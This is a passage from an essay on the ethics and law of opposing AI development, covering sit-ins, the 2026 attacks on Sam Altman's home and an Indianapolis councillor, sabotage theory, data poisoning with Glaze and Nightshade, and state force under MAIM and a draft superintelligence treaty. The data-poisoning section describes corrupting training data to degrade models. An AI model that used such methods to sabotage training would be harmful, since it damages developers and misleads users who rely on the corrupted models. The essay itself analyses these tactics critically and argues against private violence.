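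The fear is difficult to dismiss because AI developers have voiced it themselves. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that AI's rapid progress was creating "a perfect storm for a surprise seizure of power", as Financial Express reported. If the people building a technology give these warnings, and legislators act more slowly than the technology advances, an hour's inconvenience at an office door seems a very small harm to cause to get the public's attention.

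I find it hard to deny that the residents have been wronged, but the argument from consent has a limit.

People constantly impose risks on one another without asking, for example by driving. No society could get everyone to agree to all of these risks, so legislatures decide which to allow. The argument that AI developers impose risks on people without their consent is therefore a good reason to demand a public decision about AI, and perhaps to break a minor law to demand one, but a much weaker reason for a few protesters to make that decision themselves.

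### The case against it

Anyone with a confident belief can use the same reasoning. Someone who thinks abortion kills children also sees an emergency and speaks for victims who can't vote. Someone who thinks AI will cure cancer could chain the door of an agency holding up a new model, arguing that delay kills patients who never agreed to wait. Supporters of bad causes can be as sincere as supporters of good ones. Delmas acknowledges that people also resist just laws they wrongly think unjust, as many white Southerners resisted racial integration.

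Democratic procedures exist so that people who disagree this deeply can live together. A protester who loses a vote and then blocks the door is claiming more say than everyone else. This objection mostly doesn't apply to the most admired cases of civil disobedience. Southern states kept many Black citizens from voting, so those citizens had never had a fair chance to win, and that reason for disobeying would end once they had one. The Freedom Riders, who rode integrated buses through the South in 1961, also had a Supreme Court ruling on their side, which local authorities were ignoring. Protesters at Anthropic can't make the same legal argument, because no higher law forbids the company to train models.

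A general habit of lawbreaking could also do more harm than any one protest does good. If blockades became normal, they would hurt clinics and refugee charities as well as AI companies. The commenter on *Why aren't we engaging in direct action* raised a related problem, the unilateralist's curse. When anyone may act alone, as with the engineers who might corrupt a training run, whoever is most convinced decides, and the whole movement bears the consequences.

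Brownlee answers some of this. Democracy continues after the votes are counted, and legislators under pressure from lobbyists and the press can miss things that a determined minority notices. She also thinks it is unfair to blame conscientious protesters for what less conscientious people later choose to do. The threat of punishment also discourages casual lawbreaking, since few people will go to jail for a belief they hold lightly, but someone confident enough to go to jail can still be wrong.

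A fairer test is to imagine every group with an equally sincere belief doing the same thing. A city could probably tolerate all of them sitting in doorways for an hour and leaving with the police, but not blocking doors until they won. By that test, a short, open sit-in at an AI company is defensible in principle, though the last-resort condition still counts against one held just after an election. An indefinite blockade fails the test even if the protesters are right about AI, because nobody else yet has a good way to know that they are.

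People who are wrong may still deserve some leniency. Brownlee argues that the law should sometimes excuse those who act on deep conviction, because always forcing people to put the law first damages their ability to run their own lives. She thinks open protesters have a better claim to this excuse than people who disobey privately, because the protesters risk being seen. A judge who did not know whether AI was dangerous could therefore think Kaufmyn acted wrongly but deserved less blame than an ordinary trespasser.

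### Does disruption help the cause?

Brownlee writes that civil resistance is often far more effective than either aggressive tactics or conventional politics, and cites the political scientist Erica Chenoweth. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that about 53% of the nonviolent ones succeeded, against 26% of the violent ones. But most of these campaigns sought to bring down governments or end occupations, and the study didn't compare nonviolent resistance with lobbying, so it provides little evidence about whether to block a door in San Francisco.

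In *Agenda Seeding*, Wasow (2020) studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5%. Using rainfall to help separate cause from coincidence, Wasow estimated that violent protests moved 1.5 to 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans in 1968. Nonviolent protest was particularly effective when police or vigilantes attacked the protesters. AI protesters shouldn't want to rely on the sympathy such attacks create, and they can't when police offer them a place on the pavement.

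Experiments on disruptive tactics are less encouraging. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments in which participants learned about movements using milder or more extreme tactics, such as blocking a highway. The extreme tactics reduced support for the movement in all six and support for its cause in five. Participants gave their reactions soon after learning about a protest, so the results can't show what happens over several years of campaigning.

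A disruptive group may help a more moderate one. For *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024), Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, which had not blocked the motorway, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and the increase was linked to greater awareness of Just Stop Oil. The change was small, and without a comparison group it is hard to tell whether the protests caused it.

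These findings are compatible, since people can dislike a group that blocks roads and still come to support a politer group with similar aims. If AI protests work the same way, Stop AI's blockades might increase support for PauseAI while reducing support for Stop AI. But most people already had a view about climate change in 2022. The commenter on *Why aren’t we engaging in direct action* worried that early AI protests would shape public attitudes more, so a bad first impression could last.

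None of these studies is about AI. The jumps in PauseAI's sign-ups followed a break-in by AI agents and a resignation, not a protest. Campaigners could test the question fairly cheaply, before anyone else goes to jail, by showing one group a report of a lawful march and another a report of the arrests at Anthropic, then asking both whether they would support a ban.

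## Sabotage and violence

In one week of April 2026, someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who supported a data centre, and someone threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. These attacks have little in common with a sit-in, and they also differ from the sabotage that some philosophers defend, in which people damage machines but try not to hurt anyone.

Property damage means breaking or burning something that belongs to someone else. Covert impairment makes a system work worse without its owner knowing, and it may leave every machine intact. A threat is the clearest form of coercion, though it may damage nothing. An attack on a person aims to injure or kill. These categories overlap, since a fire at an occupied house damages property, terrifies the people inside and may kill them. Even a fire in an empty building can kill a firefighter, so a campaign that burns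 property will struggle to convince anyone it is nonviolent.

### What prosecutors have to prove

The main American offences differ mostly in what the person must have intended. The state offences in the table are Californian.

| Act | Offence | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Damaging someone else's property | Vandalism (Penal Code section 594) | Malice, which includes intending any wrongful act |
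| Burning a building or other property | Arson (section 451) | Setting the fire wilfully and maliciously, with no need to intend injury |
| Damaging commercial property by fire or explosives | Federal arson (18 U.S.C. 844(i)) | Intending damage, or disregarding the likelihood of it |
| Impairing a computer system or its data | Federal computer crime (18 U.S.C. 1030(a)(5)(A)) | Knowingly sending code, data or a command, and intending unauthorised damage |
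| Threatening to kill or seriously injure someone | Criminal threats (section 422) | Intending the victim to take it as a threat, even with no plan to carry it out |
| Trying to kill someone | Attempted murder (sections 664 and 187) | Intending to kill |

Malice in this sense doesn't require spite. Someone who breaks a company's cameras to save humanity still acts maliciously, because she intends to do something wrongful, though a judge may consider her motive at sentencing.

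Damage to a computer system includes impairing its data, so secretly corrupting a dataset can count as damage even if every machine keeps running. A person who breaks into a system and damages it recklessly rather than intentionally commits a lesser version of the offence.

Attempted murder is in one way harder to prove than murder, because prosecutors have to show that the attacker meant to kill. A person who knowingly endangers life and kills someone can be guilty of murder without having wanted anyone to die. So someone who throws a firebomb at a house only to frighten the people inside may be guilty of murder if one of them dies, but isn't guilty of attempted murder if they all survive.

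The United States has no general offence of domestic terrorism, so the label matters mainly at sentencing. A federal judge can sharply lengthen a sentence if the crime involved or promoted a listed offence and the offender was trying to influence the government by intimidation or coercion, or to retaliate against it. The listed offences include arson of commercial property and some computer sabotage. This enhancement might apply to someone who burns a server hall to make Congress ban frontier AI, but might not apply to someone who does it to frighten the owner.

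Jessica Reznicek received the terrorism sentencing enhancement. In 2017 she and Ruby Montoya said they had damaged the Dakota Access oil pipeline and burned construction machinery. They hurt nobody. Reznicek got eight years in prison and Montoya six. An appeals court upheld Reznicek's sentence without deciding whether the enhancement applied, because the judge had said she would have imposed eight years without it. In *Eco-sabotage as Defensive Activism*, Manson (2024) objects to grouping people who damage objects with people who bomb civilians. Doing so could also backfire, since activists who expect to be punished as terrorists may decide to commit more serious crimes.

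### The attacks of April 2026

Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home on 10 April and then threatening to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. The state charges include two counts of attempted murder, arson of a gate and attempted criminal threats, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged with Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026). He pleaded not guilty in May. He faces 19 years to life in prison if convicted, AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026) reports.

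The Justice Department (2026) has also charged him with attempting to destroy property using explosives and with possessing an unregistered firearm, which under federal law can be an incendiary bomb. The explosives charge probably applies more clearly to the office than to the house. In *Jones v. United States* (2000), which also concerned a Molotov cocktail thrown into a home, the Supreme Court held that the statute doesn't cover an owner-occupied house with no commercial use.

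Much of the dispute is about what Moreno-Gama intended. Federal prosecutors say he was carrying a document in which he admitted trying to kill the chief executive and urged others to kill AI executives and investors. They said they would treat the attacks as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed he meant to change public policy or coerce officials, according to *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. His public defender, Diamond Ward, accused prosecutors of "turning a vandalism case into an attempted murder", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*.

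Ward says Moreno-Gama was suffering from acute psychosis. In California, a defendant can use evidence of a mental disorder to show that he didn't actually form an intent to kill. He generally can't use it that way against a charge of arson, which requires no such intent, though he could still plead insanity. So a jury could accept that Moreno-Gama never meant to kill anyone and still convict him of arson over the gate.

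In July a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether there was enough evidence for a trial. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), Moreno-Gama has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, in which a court suspends the prosecution while the defendant gets treatment, but his lawyers weren't seeking it at the time. The law presumes him innocent unless he is convicted.

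Two days after the firebomb, police arrested two people on suspicion of negligently firing a gun. A local newspaper described the incident as an apparent second attack on Altman's home, but Zvi noted that OpenAI said it had nothing to do with Altman. It probably doesn't belong in a count of attacks on AI executives.

Four days before the firebomb, someone fired 13 shots at the Indianapolis home of Ron Gibson, a city councillor, and left a note reading "No Data Centers", according to Semafor's *Data-center proponents targeted by shooter* (2026). Nobody was hurt, but bullets landed a few steps from the table where Gibson's eight-year-old son plays. Gibson had publicly backed a data centre in his district the week before. Police called the shooting "isolated" and "targeted" but gave no details of a suspect or motive, according to Wu's *Shots fired at home of Indiana politician*.

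If police find the gunman, prosecutors would again have to show an intent to kill to prove attempted murder. Firing into an occupied home is a felony in Indiana even without that intent. The state also has a crime of intimidation, which includes threatening someone to make them fear retaliation for a lawful act. Supporting a rezoning is lawful, so threatening an official for it can be intimidation even if nobody fires a shot.

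The note suggests that the motive was a local objection to data centres rather than a fear of extinction. Neither attack is known to have delayed the development of a model or the construction of a building.

### Sabotage as defence of others

A much better case for sabotage starts from self-defence. Arridge (2023), in *Should We Blow Up a Pipeline?*, imagines a man called Bob who attacks you for no good reason and will break your arm unless you break his little finger. You may break his finger because he has made himself *liable* to that harm, so you don't wrong him by inflicting it. He isn't liable to being killed, because that would be out of proportion to a broken arm. If you can't defend yourself, a passer-by may defend you.

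Arridge extends this reasoning to companies that cause climate change:

1. Runaway climate change will severely harm many people, including people not yet born.
2. Certain companies culpably and wrongly contribute a great deal to it.
3. Anyone who culpably and wrongly harms others becomes liable to defensive harm that is effective and proportionate.
4. The victims, or people acting for them, may inflict that harm unless something else weighs against it.
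5. Destroying a company's property can be an effective and proportionate way to stop or slow the harm.

It follows that there is some justification for effective and proportionate sabotage as defence. Arridge calls this justification "pro tanto", meaning that other considerations can outweigh it. For example, you shouldn't break Bob's finger if doing so would cause enormous harm to a bystander, even though Bob would have no complaint.

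Manson reaches a similar conclusion, with conditions borrowed from the ethics of war. The sabotage must have a just cause, such as countering a threat to people's right to life. It must have a reasonable chance of success, since a futile defence doesn't protect anyone. It must also be proportionate and necessary, and it may target property but not people.

The two philosophers disagree about when sabotage is necessary. Manson treats it as a last resort, after lawful means and civil disobedience. Arridge thinks this asks too much of victims. Suppose you could stop an attacker by tickling his cheek. If you have no way of knowing that he is ticklish, it is permissible to hit him instead. Arridge therefore asks whether a defence is effective given what the defender can reasonably know, which leaves room for sabotage when gentler methods might work but are less likely to.

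### Applying the argument to AI

The argument for using defensive force against a company that takes a 10% chance of killing everyone doesn't fail just because the company may never hurt anyone. Someone who puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a stranger's head and pulls the trigger is liable to defensive force, even though the stranger will probably survive.

It is less clear that AI developers are as culpable as the man with the revolver. Arridge argues that oil companies are culpable because they have long known their work is extremely harmful and could have avoided it. Heads of AI companies have publicly acknowledged the danger, but they disagree about its size, and some sincerely believe that a careful company at the frontier makes everyone safer. If they are honestly mistaken, they are less culpable. They might also say that competition leaves them little choice.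 Arridge rejects a similar excuse from oil companies because they lobbied to shape the system that supposedly constrains them. OpenAI has also lobbied against some AI laws.

Manson worries that saboteurs force their private morality on everyone else, and would therefore allow sabotage only in defence of something nobody may reasonably reject, such as the right to life. By that test, no cause could be better than defending humanity from extinction. But the dispute over AI is mostly about facts. Manson's test would exclude someone with strange values, but not a man who sabotages a vaccine laboratory because he wrongly believes it is about to release a plague. A public justification for sabotage would also need evidence that people outside the movement could accept, and experts still disagree enormously about the probability of catastrophe.

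#### Could it work?

Reznicek and Montoya's sabotage is the best example for those who think a few people can achieve a lot. By an activist group's estimate, which Manson uses for illustration, they caused about $6 million in damage and delayed the oil by about two months. Thousands of people delayed it by roughly as long in the whole protest campaign.

Damaging one data centre wouldn't stop frontier AI development the way a hole stops a pipeline, because developers keep copies of their models and can move work to other data centres or rent capacity. Suppose saboteurs destroyed 1% of frontier compute, replacing it took six months, and developers made up 80% of the loss in the meantime. Destroying that much equipment would be an enormous crime, but the direct delay, by the formula, would be 0.01 × 6 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.012 months, or about nine hours.

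Opponents of the Digital Gateway in Virginia did far better by going to court, and nobody went to prison for it.

The kind of harm the sabotage prevents also matters. Manson discusses Sea Shepherd, a conservation group that has sunk or damaged whaling ships. Japan's whalers admitted that the group's actions reduced their catch by hundreds of whales a year. Each whale that escaped was a success, even though whaling continued. Similarly, keeping a tonne of carbon dioxide out of the atmosphere does a little good. But someone trying to prevent extinction can't save part of humanity by delaying part of a training run. She has to hope that the delay makes a catastrophe less likely, for example because people use the time for safety research, and nine hours isn't much time for that.

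Manson and Arridge both answer the charge that sabotage is futile. Manson points out that an act may achieve little alone but matter as part of a long campaign. Arridge adds that sabotage makes investment riskier, so companies may build less. Semafor reports that companies already have to account for the cost of security and repairs. But they are investing so much in AI that the cost of guards and insurance probably won't change many decisions. Companies that fear sabotage would also have good reason to keep outsiders away, including independent evaluators, and to watch their own staff more closely. That would make it harder to find out whether their systems are safe.

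#### Proportion and bystanders

A saboteur who justifies property damage by saying that AI might kill everyone should weigh the damage against how much her own act would reduce that risk. The reduction may be tiny, or the act may even increase the risk. If she weighs the damage against human extinction itself, she is counting a benefit she can't deliver. Almost any amount of damage looks proportionate by that comparison, which should make people suspicious of it.

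The people who suffer may also have nothing to do with frontier AI. A data centre can serve a lab, a hospital and a bank, and the company that owns it may not train models. Arridge thinks careful planning can keep the risk to bystanders acceptable in some cases. This is harder to believe for AI, because an outsider can't know who depends on a given machine. Someone who secretly corrupts a model likewise doesn't know whether a doctor will rely on its answers.

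Arridge also considers the economic harm that sabotage could do to poor people, for example if an attack on a pipeline raises oil prices. He replies that the saboteur may not be responsible for this harm, because governments and markets come between it and the attack. But AI companies could use the same excuse when a stranger misuses their models. He also replies that a temporary harm to people alive today may be justified by a far greater benefit to countless future generations, but that reasoning would permit almost anything if the benefit were preventing extinction.

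#### Backlash and necessity

Even slight political damage would cancel out the nine hours gained. If an attack reduced by 0.1 percentage points the chance of passing a law that would delay frontier AI by a year, the expected loss would be 0.001 × 12 = 0.012 months, or about nine hours.

Arridge doubts that sabotage generally backfires, because some successful movements, including first-wave feminism and the campaign against apartheid, had members who destroyed property. Perhaps the saboteurs made the moderates look more reasonable, but the movements' success doesn't show that the moderates would have failed without them. Manson cites evidence that the public disapproves of environmental sabotage more when environmental parties are gaining ground in elections than when they are losing it. If the same is true of AI, sabotage would be especially unpopular in late 2026, because voters have just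 approved dozens of local limits on data centres.

Those votes also weaken the claim that sabotage is necessary. Manson holds that people should avoid sabotage while lawful means have a reasonable chance of working and the threat to life isn't imminent. Someone who expects a catastrophe within months could argue that Congress will be too slow. Arridge's looser condition would help their case only if sabotage were more likely to work than campaigning, and for AI it seems much less likely to.

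#### Why the argument stops at property

Arridge's example involves breaking a man's finger, but Manson gives two reasons why the argument doesn't also allow attacks on executives. First, the harm almost always comes through some object, so disabling the object would be enough and hurting a person is unnecessary. Second, killing people is disproportionate because it would terrorise the public, encourage other killers and invite repression.

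These reasons apply at least as well to AI. An executive asleep at home isn't attacking anyone, and his company could carry on without him. Manson accepts that the theory depends on the line between property and people, and would reject eco-sabotage altogether if that line didn't hold, because the theory would then justify murder.

### "If you really believed it"

After the firebombing, some people online told those who fear extinction that they must be either dangerous or insincere. One wrote that attacking Altman was "either completely insane or it’s totally sensible". Zvi, who collected these remarks, answers that violence would not work, and that it would be wrong even if it did.

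The first answer is about consequences. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote that "High stakes don’t transform bad strategies into good ones." A parent who can't swim doesn't save a drowning child by jumping in, however much she loves the child. Attacks could also discredit everyone who criticises AI and give governments an excuse to suppress protest. Officials might start treating AI mainly as a security matter, with more secrecy and less public oversight. That would make an international agreement harder to reach, which would be especially bad for people who think only such an agreement can prevent a catastrophe.

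This answer is persuasive, but it depends on whether violence works, so it gives someone who is convinced his plan would succeed no reason to hold back. Some critics have noticed this and claim that anyone who calls violence ineffective is admitting they would use it if it were effective. Zvi finds this absurd. He says people talk about effectiveness because it is the less obvious point, and nearly everyone already agrees that violence is immoral.

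The second answer is a rule against all political violence. Zvi holds this rule, though he doesn't count the state's enforcement of the law as political violence, and Yudkowsky also distinguishes lawful force from private attacks. One of Zvi's readers objected that most states began in violence and that overthrowing a corrupt one may require more violence. This is a reasonable objection to a rule for all times and places, but a weak one in a country where opponents of AI have just won votes.

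Even someone who is certain that breaking the rule would save everyone has reason to keep it, partly because, as with blockades, other people are just as certain of the opposite. According to Zvi, some supporters of faster AI have called for violence against those who would slow it, reasoning that AI will cure diseases and so anyone who delays it is a murderer. The AI critic Gary Marcus said that an investor had called for violence against him. If a sincere belief that millions will die justified an attack, both sides would be justified in attacking each other.

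That is also an argument from consequences, but it concerns what happens when everyone reasons this way, not what one attack would achieve. A rule against private violence lets people safely tell each other that their work may kill everyone. Other people defend the rule because they think killing someone who isn't attacking anybody violates his rights, even if it would save others.

Someone can consistently believe that AI will probably kill everyone and still refuse to hurt anyone, though she has to admit that following a rule against violence would turn out worse in some imaginable case. Most people already think like this about other things. Many who believe that abortion is murder would never harm a doctor, and few people conclude that they must be lying about what they believe.

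### Data poisoning

Data poisoning means altering training data so that a model learns something false. People can use it to protect their own work or to sabotage other people's.

Researchers at the University of Chicago have made two well-known tools for artists. Glaze, released in 2023, makes small changes to a picture so that a model trained on it has trouble imitating the artist's style. Nightshade, released in 2024, alters pictures so that a model trained on enough of them may learn to confuse one kind of object with another. The researchers say they want to make unlicensed pictures costly to use so that developers will pay artists for permission, and that they don't want to break models.

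An artist who uses Glaze on her own pictures is acting much like someone who locks her door. She hasn't touched anyone else's computer, and a developer who leaves her pictures alone loses nothing. The developer can still choose whether to use them, especially if she says on her website that she has altered them.

Nightshade is harder to judge because, if it works, a model may get worse at drawing dogs for customers who never took anything from the artist. Her ownership of the pictures doesn't settle whether this is acceptable, since owners can't do whatever they like even to a thief on their own property. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), an Iowa couple had set a shotgun to fire at anyone who entered a bedroom in their unoccupied farmhouse, and it badly injured a man who had come to steal old bottles and jars. The state's supreme court held the couple liable, even though he was trespassing. The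 artist has a much better case than the couple did, because a spoiled drawing of a dog is far less serious than a shotgun wound.

American law on this is unsettled. A prosecutor might argue that the artist knowingly sent data that damaged a computer system. She could answer that the developer's software downloaded the picture itself, and that she meant to protect her work, not to damage anything. Her claim about intent would be weaker if she had written online that she hoped to ruin the model.

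Suppose a campaigner who fears AI plants false material in public datasets and reference sites to make all models worse. This is sabotage, even if she never breaks into a computer. She isn't protecting work of her own, so developers can't avoid the harm by respecting her wishes about how it is used, and she relies on their not finding out. Large companies can filter data and go back to older, clean copies, so the damage would fall more heavily on university researchers, small developers and anyone who reads the reference sites. It might not delay frontier AI at all. If it did succeed, people might rely on models with faults that nobody knew about, which would work against her own concern for safety.

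Many cases fall in between. Ten thousand illustrators might announce that they will all alter their own pictures until developers agree to pay, which looks a lot like a strike. Or one person might generate a million worthless pictures, poison them and put them online. She owns the pictures, but she made them only so that developers would take them. It helps to ask whether she would be satisfied if developers left her pictures alone. The illustrators might prefer to be paid, but they would at least have protected their work, while she would have achieved nothing.

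## Force used by states

A pilot who destroys a data centre on orders may be acting lawfully, even though a campaigner would go to prison for causing the same damage. Governments claim an authority that campaigners lack, but that doesn't explain why this authority should matter to the people they attack.

### Predictable and avoidable

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, published in April 2026 after the attack on Sam Altman's home, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that state force can be predictable and avoidable in a way that private violence is not. He starts from the humorist P. J. O'Rourke's remark that governments collect all taxes at gunpoint, and he agrees that law rests on force. But in a well-run state, people can learn the rules, and someone who pays her taxes knows that nobody will shoot her over them. The force also comes from only a few sources, such as her city and her country. Altman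 could obey a law against building superintelligence, but he couldn't meet the demands of every stranger who might attack him with a firebomb.

Yudkowsky doesn't claim that predictable force is always just. A peasant who must hand over two-thirds of his harvest is badly treated even if he knows when the collector will come, but he is still better off than if bandits might come at any time.

Yudkowsky also argues that only lawful force could work. Shutting down 5% of AI research wouldn't save 5% of the people AI might kill, because the same disaster would happen slightly later. If one company collapsed, its rivals would buy its chips. A ban therefore has to apply everywhere, which no private attacker can achieve and no bill in Congress could achieve alone. His argument is a little too strong, since even a partial delay could help if researchers used it to make AI safer. But an attack on a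 data centre would delay development by hours, when researchers would need months or years.

One reader accepted that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism but denied that only states can provide it. The reader argued that the English Parliament's force against Charles I in the 1640s was legitimate because it upheld norms the king was violating, not because Parliament was part of the state. States can also be capricious, and some suppress the institutions that might hold them to account.

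This is a good objection to the idea that state authority is enough. A gang's violence is also predictable and avoidable if the gang publishes its protection rates and never hurts anyone who pays. A decent legal system also gives people some say over the rules, lets a court decide who broke them and punishes officials who exceed them. But the reader went further, and thought nobody should hope that sane people without recourse will not act against those who seem to be trying to kill everyone. The example of Parliament doesn't support that. Parliament was an assembly with its own rules, whereas a lone attacker answers to nobody, and Americans who fear AI do have recourse.

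The objection is more serious between countries because they have no common legislature or police force. A government that bombs a foreign data centre is judging its own case, much as a vigilante does.

### From export controls to air strikes

Governments can do a lot to slow AI abroad before they use force.

| Measure | What a government does | Usual legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Stops its own companies from selling chips abroad | Generally lawful, subject to trade agreements |
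| Treaty limits | Agrees with others to cap training or research | Bind only the states that consent |
| Inspections | Sends officials to check foreign chips and sites | Need consent, often given in a treaty |
| Sanctions | Cuts off trade, money or travel | Often lawful, and compulsory if the UN Security Council orders them |
| Covert sabotage | Secretly damages a foreign AI project | Often unlawful, and may count as force |
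| Military strikes | Destroys chips or buildings | Unlawful without consent, a valid claim of self-defence or Security Council authorisation |

A country facing export controls can try to make its own chips, and one facing sanctions can put up with the cost. Sabotage and military strikes leave it no such choice, so they are the international equivalent of obstruction.

### The draft superintelligence agreement

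The most detailed plan for using all six measures comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until people know how to build it safely.

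The draft bans any training run that uses more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. People could go on using existing models. The limits are low enough that the agreement would have prohibited DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. By comparison, California's SB 53 covers only developers that use more than 10^26.

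A cap on compute wouldn't be enough, because algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and could then go unmonitored. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient general-purpose training and better AI chips. It exempts research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, that doesn't advance general capabilities.

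Chips are fairly easy to check. Anyone whose chips have more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Governments would trace existing chips through supply records, electricity use and intelligence. At first, inspectors would need continuing physical access, because owners could probably get around remote monitoring.

Research is harder to check, since a few people with ordinary computers might do it in secret. Officials would interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations, and member states would offer asylum to whistleblowers. A country would also have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the agreement's Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. Either could therefore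 block an inspection of itself, although each country's intelligence services would also be watching the other.

The drafters acknowledge that their plan gives up America's lead, could expose secrets and creates powers that governments might abuse. But they think racing to superintelligence is riskier overall and more likely to lead to authoritarian rule. They also admit that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist.

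#### Article XII

Article XII of the draft, "Protective Actions", lets a member use force if it has credible evidence that a state or anyone else is developing superintelligence in breach of the rules, or is about to. The member may sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize chips, or destroy AI hardware with military strikes.

The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in urgent cases, the member must first try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. As soon as security permits, it must publish a statement that identifies its targets and the conditions for stopping. It may not annex territory or use the action as a pretext to overthrow a government. If it follows these rules, other members promise not to retaliate.

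This makes force more predictable, but the attacker still decides when to use it. The Executive Council reviews an action but doesn't have to approve it beforehand, and the states best able to carry out a strike would sit on the council. The exception for urgent cases is also very wide. Article XII stresses how fast a threat from superintelligence could develop, so a government could call almost any violation urgent.

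A country that leaves the agreement is still subject to Article XII. To leave, it must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large groups of chips. Members may attack it if it later works towards superintelligence. The article also covers countries that never joined. They can avoid attack by not building superintelligence, but they had no part in making the rule.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

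In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, described a form of deterrence they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, which could begin without a treaty. If one state tried to dominate others by building superintelligence, rival states would sabotage its project, first covertly and then, if necessary, by attacking its data centres. A state that expected this would have less reason to try. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that something similar may develop by default.

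Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, identify three main assumptions:

1. The first country with superintelligence could dominate even rivals with nuclear weapons.
2. A rival would rather risk war than let this happen.
3. The leading country would rather slow down than fight.

Each side must also be able to see what the other is building and damage it.

The first assumption is doubtful. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* points out that countries can isolate their nuclear command systems from outside networks, and that dozens of warheads might survive an attempt to disable an arsenal. Its author gives the argument's opening premise about a 70% chance of being true, partly because China's leaders may not take such speculative threats seriously. If the argument needed two more steps, each 70% likely given the ones before, the chance that all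 three hold would be about 34%.

#### Detection

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes two mistakes the United States could make. It might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack needlessly, or it might count chips carefully and miss a new algorithm that matters more. DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials, and its developers credited better algorithms for much of its success.

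False alarms could outnumber correct ones even if intelligence were good. Suppose 5% of a rival's large projects are bids for dominance, and spies raise the alarm over 90% of those and 10% of the harmless projects. For every 1,000 projects, they would raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones. A government that attacked after every alarm would hit a harmless project about two-thirds of the time.

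#### Unclear thresholds

Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI progress is harder to recognise than a nuclear launch because it comes in small steps, and a rival may never find one that seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a large number of AIs doing research without human help would be a clear enough signal. They add that threats can work without precise limits. American generals have suggested they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and nobody has tested that threat by taking down the power grid.

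Everyone would notice if the grid went down, but companies automate research gradually, so a foreign intelligence service would struggle to tell when human researchers no longer made a difference. METR already attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to the use of AI.

#### Escalation

Sabotage could also start the war it is meant to prevent. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race for superintelligence creates this danger anyway, and that MAIM would reduce it through warnings, talks and inspections. They also say deterrence works even if nobody knows who carried out the sabotage. That may be true, but a government that can't identify its attacker might retaliate against the wrong country.

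The threat of sabotage may also be too weak to deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, observed that a state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or a rival destroys it, so it might as well keep going and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state that persisted would have to spend heavily on protection and face harsher measures. The harsher measures that make MAIM a more credible deterrent also make it more dangerous if it fails.

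Better security creates a similar problem. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects become very hard to hack or sabotage covertly, only missile threats would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states not to protect their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. But companies need strong security to keep criminals from stealing their models.

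Some of MAIM's critics would rely less on threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) proposes making the United States better able to withstand attacks by AI-equipped rivals, without trying to slow AI. This plan might well make war less likely, but it offers little to someone who thinks AI itself is the main danger.

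### What international law allows

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits states from threatening or using force against one another. The ban on threats matters for MAIM because it would ideally work through threats alone. In a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that if using force would be illegal, threatening to use it is illegal too.

A missile strike is plainly force. Secretly spoiling a training run might not be if no equipment breaks, though it could still be illegal interference in another country's affairs. Stuxnet, a cyberweapon reportedly made by the United States and Israel, is much more likely to count as force because it physically wrecked Iranian centrifuges.

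#### Self-defence

Article 51 of the Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers think a state may also act just before an attack. They often cite the *Caroline* affair, which began when British forces destroyed an American steamboat in 1837. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, replied that the need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means".

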